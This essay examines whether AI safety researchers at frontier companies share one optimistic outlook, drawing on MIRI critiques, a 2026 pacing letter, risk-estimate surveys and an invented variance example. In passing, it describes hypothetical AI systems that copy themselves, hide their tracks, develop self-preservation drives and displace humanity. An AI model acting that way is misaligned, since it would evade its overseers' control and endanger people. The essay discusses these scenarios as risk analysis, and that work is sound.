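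Anthropic's rapid growth may be weakening any sorting by views on risk. By Zeki's estimate, its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. At that rate, at least 60% of the staff after a year are new. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried about people joining for the money and not the mission. He had reason to worry in 2026, when anyone who joined early enough could expect to profit from the share sale. On the first day of trading in November, the shares closed 17% above the offer price, and each of the seven cofounders held stock worth more than $20 billion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. New employees can no longer join before the sale, so their reasons for choosing Anthropic may be a little easier to interpret.

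## Are the companies' safety teams a single optimistic bloc?

Opinion within AI companies' safety teams varies widely, and several of their best-known members have said that nobody is on track to solve alignment. Some of the industry's harshest critics still talk about safety staff as one group with one outlook, whichever company employs them. These critics are right that safety staff usually worry less than they do.

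### What the critics say

The critics closest to the view that the safety teams are a single optimistic bloc work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Its head, Nate Soares, wrote a post going through each clause of the July 2026 letter on pacing, and Mowshowitz reproduces the post with replies.

The letter began by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this wasn't guaranteed. Soares found this an odd way to describe a technology when experts disagree about whether it has "a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization". He wrote that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed like that about it.

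He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous. Readers would take it to mean AI agents that break into other companies, while signers could take it to mean AI systems that copy themselves, hide their tracks and eventually displace humanity. He saw little point in "security measures" against an AI that keeps making itself smarter. He would have written that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Still, he called the letter progress and praised its admission that AI research might speed up beyond anyone's control.

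Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording, because many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop". That is a good reason not to judge the signers by the text, which more than a thousand people had to accept. Some of them left much blunter comments, such as Leo Gao's about a "deadly race". The letter probably understates the danger as many of its signers see it.

Soares was contrasting experts in general, not safety staff with outsiders. Joe Rogero, also of MIRI, comes closer to the single-bloc view in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a 2025 post advising engineers not to work at frontier companies. Rogero grants that the companies put different amounts of emphasis on alignment, but says "none are on track to solve the hard problems". Rogero judges companies by whether they can notice that their efforts are failing and stop. The post says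 every major company fails this test and warns new recruits that they "likely will too" if they join.

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute describes one camp that wants to race to superintelligence safely and another that doesn't want to race at all. He warns against assuming that everyone paid by a frontier company belongs to the first camp. Someone at a leading company told him they would have signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence if they hadn't feared for their career.

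So the critics are more careful than the view that people often attribute to them. That view combines three separate claims:

1. Safety staff at frontier companies are less worried than outside critics.
2. They are about equally worried at every company.
3. They all think people can solve alignment in time.

### Less worried than whom?

The first claim is right when the comparison is with MIRI, since few if any safety researchers at these companies have publicly given a figure above 90%. But Soares's two ranges leave out everyone between 20% and 90%, and some safety staff may belong there. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" has no upper limit. Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, has put his estimate between 10% and 90%, a range so wide that it reveals little about his view.

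The estimates in Soares's lower range aren't close together either. A 2% chance means odds of 1 to 49, and a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, so the odds differ by a factor of about 12. The odds at 20% and 90% differ by a factor of 36. Someone at 90% can easily miss the differences among people at 20% or below, because all of those estimates are much lower than their own.

People who put the risk at 2% and people who put it at 20% hold different views, though critics have a reason to treat them alike. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that bridge engineers generally aim for less than one chance in 100,000 of serious structural failure over 50 years. A 2% risk is 2,000 times that limit and a 20% risk is 20,000 times, so anyone applying the standard would stop the work in either case. That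 is a fair argument about what companies should do.

Outside critics also vary in how worried they are. Yann LeCun and Sayash Kapoor, for example, are both far less worried than Hubinger. Most AI researchers seem to be less worried too, since the median estimate of the risk in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 5% over a whole century.

The comparison therefore depends on which outsiders you ask. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a report on interviews with safety specialists, acknowledges that nobody from MIRI was available to take part, although many interviewees criticized it. The sample therefore lacked the most alarmed people. It also lacked the least alarmed, because everyone interviewed already gave at least some credence to the idea that AI is an existential risk.

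People also move between the two groups. When Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team, two very worried people moved from the staff to the critics.

### Are they equally worried everywhere?

The views of Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, are a good reason to doubt the second claim. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, most people in AI safety expect AI to develop goals disastrously unlike humanity's unless people work extremely hard to prevent it. Shah told Wiblin there was "no particularly compelling argument" that this happens by default. He works on preventing it because he thinks it is plausible enough to justify a lot of effort.

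Samuel Marks of Anthropic, by contrast, thinks researchers can only nudge AI systems toward better behavior. He and Shah could both be right, because a system could turn out well by default even if nobody could reliably make it do so. But Shah's position is much more optimistic.

The differences within a company can be just as large. Gao and the more relaxed Boaz Barak both work on safety at OpenAI. At DeepMind, eight members of the alignment team responded in 2022 to the list of reasons why AI would kill everyone. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* arranges their anonymous answers from agreement to disagreement, with a caveat that the eight don't speak for the lab's other safety researchers.

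The companies probably differ in some ways too, since Anthropic's safety researchers have been more outspoken about extinction than DeepMind's. But the safety leads at four of the companies signed the same letter in July.

Neel Nanda of DeepMind was glad to see a "consensus across labs" on that letter, but the signers disagreed about who should design the mechanisms for slowing AI development. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed the request for government support but would prefer that companies first design the mechanisms voluntarily, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination*.

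MIRI's case against the companies doesn't depend on the second claim. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page on the book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky distinguish more cautious companies from less cautious ones, but call the cautious ones "still reckless". They don't think any team could build superintelligence safely with anything like today's methods. If they are right, Anthropic and xAI would cause the same disaster by building it, however much their staff differ.

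### What an average hides

Even if someone found out exactly what every safety researcher believes, a single average could make very different teams look alike. Here is an invented example. Three companies employ all the safety staff, and each person estimates the chance of catastrophe:

| Company | Share of all safety staff | Average estimate | Share × average | Distance from 14 | Share × distance squared |
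|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3 | 4 | 4.8 |
| C | 20% | 5% | 1 | 9 | 16.2 |
| Total | 100% | | 14 | | 39 |

The pooled average is 10 + 3 + 1 = 14%. A journalist could truthfully report that safety staff put the risk at 14%, even though the average at A is four times the average at C.

Company A accounts for 10 of those 14 points because it has half the staff and the highest average. If A and C swapped staff sizes but kept their averages, the pooled figure would fall to 9.5% without any company becoming less worried.

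To find out how much the employer matters, you also need to know how much colleagues disagree. Statisticians measure this with the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. It splits neatly into two parts:

total variance = variance between companies + variance within companies

The last column of the table gives the first part, 39. For the second, suppose that estimates within each company have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, which makes the variance 12², or 144. The total is 183, and the first part is about 21% of it.

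A person's employer explains about a fifth of the variation, despite the fourfold gap between company averages. If you guessed 14% for everyone, your typical error would be 13.5 points (the square root of 183). If you guessed the average for each person's company instead, your typical error would still be 12 points.

An average of 5% can have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points even though no estimate can be below zero. This would happen if nine in ten people at a company said 1% and the tenth said 41%. Some people at the company with the lowest average would then give estimates twice as high as the average at the company with the highest.

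The result depends heavily on how much colleagues disagree. If the standard deviation within each company were only 4 points, the employer would explain about 71% of the variation. Nobody has published the real figure, so employers may matter a great deal.

### What surveys can and can't add

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, about why they do or don't worry about AI risk. Field found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, tends to think others exaggerate catastrophic risks, and expects to be able to switch off a misbehaving system. The other expects advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

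The clusters overlap, though. About 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Respondents who knew the safety literature tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves. Respondents more familiar with it were less inclined to believe that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

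Field suggests that people may be skeptical more because they are unfamiliar with the arguments than because they reject them. The causation could also run the other way, with worried people choosing to read more about safety. A short passage that Field gave participants barely changed their minds.

The survey also asked people in different professions whether catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. This supports the idea that safety researchers resemble one another more than they resemble their colleagues in other jobs. But all nine averages Field reports for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a Cambridge fellowship, not from frontier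 companies.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The published results group all industry respondents together, so they can't show whether OpenAI's staff differ from Google's.

Surveys that do separate employers are rare. Rob Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, from 2021, marks each answer by employer, including OpenAI and DeepMind. But only 44 people answered, and only 27 said where they worked, which leaves about five for each organization. If their estimates had the same standard deviation as in the invented example, the margin of error for an average of n answers would be roughly:

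margin of error = 1.96 × 12 / √n

With five people, the uncertainty is about 10.5 points either way, which is too much to distinguish company B from company C, or even A from B, with any confidence. With 100 people it would be about 2.4 points, but some of these companies may not have 100 safety researchers. We also can't infer from 2021 answers what people think after the events of 2026.

### Having no plan and giving fairly low odds

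The third claim is the easiest to reject. Hubinger has said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Michael Tontchev of Meta said much the same about the safeguards when he signed the pacing letter. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy doubted that alignment is something people solve once, and thought it would need continual investment.

It may seem strange that someone could have no plan for aligning superintelligence and still think humanity will probably survive. But an estimate of extinction combines several uncertainties. Leaving aside other ways that AI could kill everyone, it looks roughly like this:

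p(extinction) = p(superintelligence arrives) × p(nobody can align it by then) × p(it kills everyone if misaligned)

Someone might see a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives, a 60% chance that people won't know how to align it if it does, and a 40% chance of extinction if both happen. They would report a 14% chance of extinction, which is within Soares's lower range, even though they think each of the first two is more likely than not.

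MIRI would put the last number close to 100%. That one change would raise the same person's estimate from 14% to 36%. So safety staff and MIRI may disagree partly about what a misaligned superintelligence would do, and they might agree about how badly alignment research is going.

Soares and Yudkowsky compare AI companies to a contractor who has never built a bridge and promises that there is at most a 20% chance of running into obstacles. They argue that without a detailed plan or past experience, such a number sounds like what people say when they can't deny a risk but don't want to worry anyone. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that safety staff's estimates are high enough. It is less convincing as evidence that they want to avoid worrying people, at least for Hubinger, whose post helped make extinction a national news story.

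### They all took the job

A better argument for the single-bloc view doesn't rely on anyone's stated estimate. Everyone on these teams has chosen to work for a company that is building the technology, and people who found that unacceptable either never applied or left.

*Making Sense of the Death Race* makes this argument about the companies' founders. It reports first-hand conversations with many of the people now running the leading labs, from before those companies existed. In this account, the people who really understood the threat didn't start AI companies, and those who did had "found some way to convince themselves that everything would be fine". Rogero extends the argument to employees. Rogero thinks companies under pressure to advance will favor safety work that helps the next product or makes further scaling look acceptable, and that this pressure can distort what staff believe.

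There is some evidence that people's views on AI vary with their choice of field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that the median person working on AGI expected it about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that area. "Optimistic" here means expecting AI soon, not expecting it to be safe. AI Impacts notes that expertise might explain the gap.

It is similarly hard to tell whether people inside the companies agree because of what they know or because they conform. Axios points out that frontier companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so their staff may know something the critics don't. It also describes Anthropic employees who spend their nights and weekends discussing AI with people just as absorbed in it, which could make their opinions more alike without making them more accurate.

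Taking a safety job at a frontier AI company is weak evidence that a researcher thinks the risk of catastrophe is low. Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 60% and thinks that joining would cut it to 59.9%. Another puts it at 5% and thinks that joining would raise it to 5.1%. Pay aside, the first should join and the second shouldn't. The decision depends on how they expect joining to change the risk, and even a very pessimistic researcher can expect to reduce it slightly.

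Soares and Yudkowsky recognize that pessimists may join for worse reasons too. An engineer could believe that everyone will probably die, decide that one person's work makes no difference, and take the salary. They quote Elon Musk saying in 2025 that he had realized AI was coming whether or not he took part, so he would "rather be a participant".

Most safety staff probably share the belief that working inside these companies helps, or at least does no harm. They could all be wrong about this, however much they disagree about the odds of catastrophe. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a shared mistake like this has already happened at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

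Around 2018, researchers discussed three closely related ideas for supervising systems smarter than people. The practical work that followed was mostly reinforcement learning from human feedback, which later helped turn language models into ChatGPT. Some researchers also argued that using up the easy advances early would make later progress slower and safer. One critic thinks people can justify speeding up almost anything with this argument, and that a desire for influence or money made it more attractive.

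Even this account describes disagreement within the group. It reports that Paul Christiano opposed Dario Amodei's plan to help alignment by building larger language models at OpenAI, while Geoffrey Irving supported it. It also says that alignment researchers consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of similar size.

Rogero expected that an employee who sounded the alarm could do so only once, and would then be kept away from sensitive work. Hubinger and Marks warned the public in September, and Hubinger still leads his team. But they were stating opinions, not revealing company secrets, so their case is easier than the one Rogero had in mind.

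Rogero's test also asks for more than warnings. The company itself has to stop, and safety staff can't make that decision alone.
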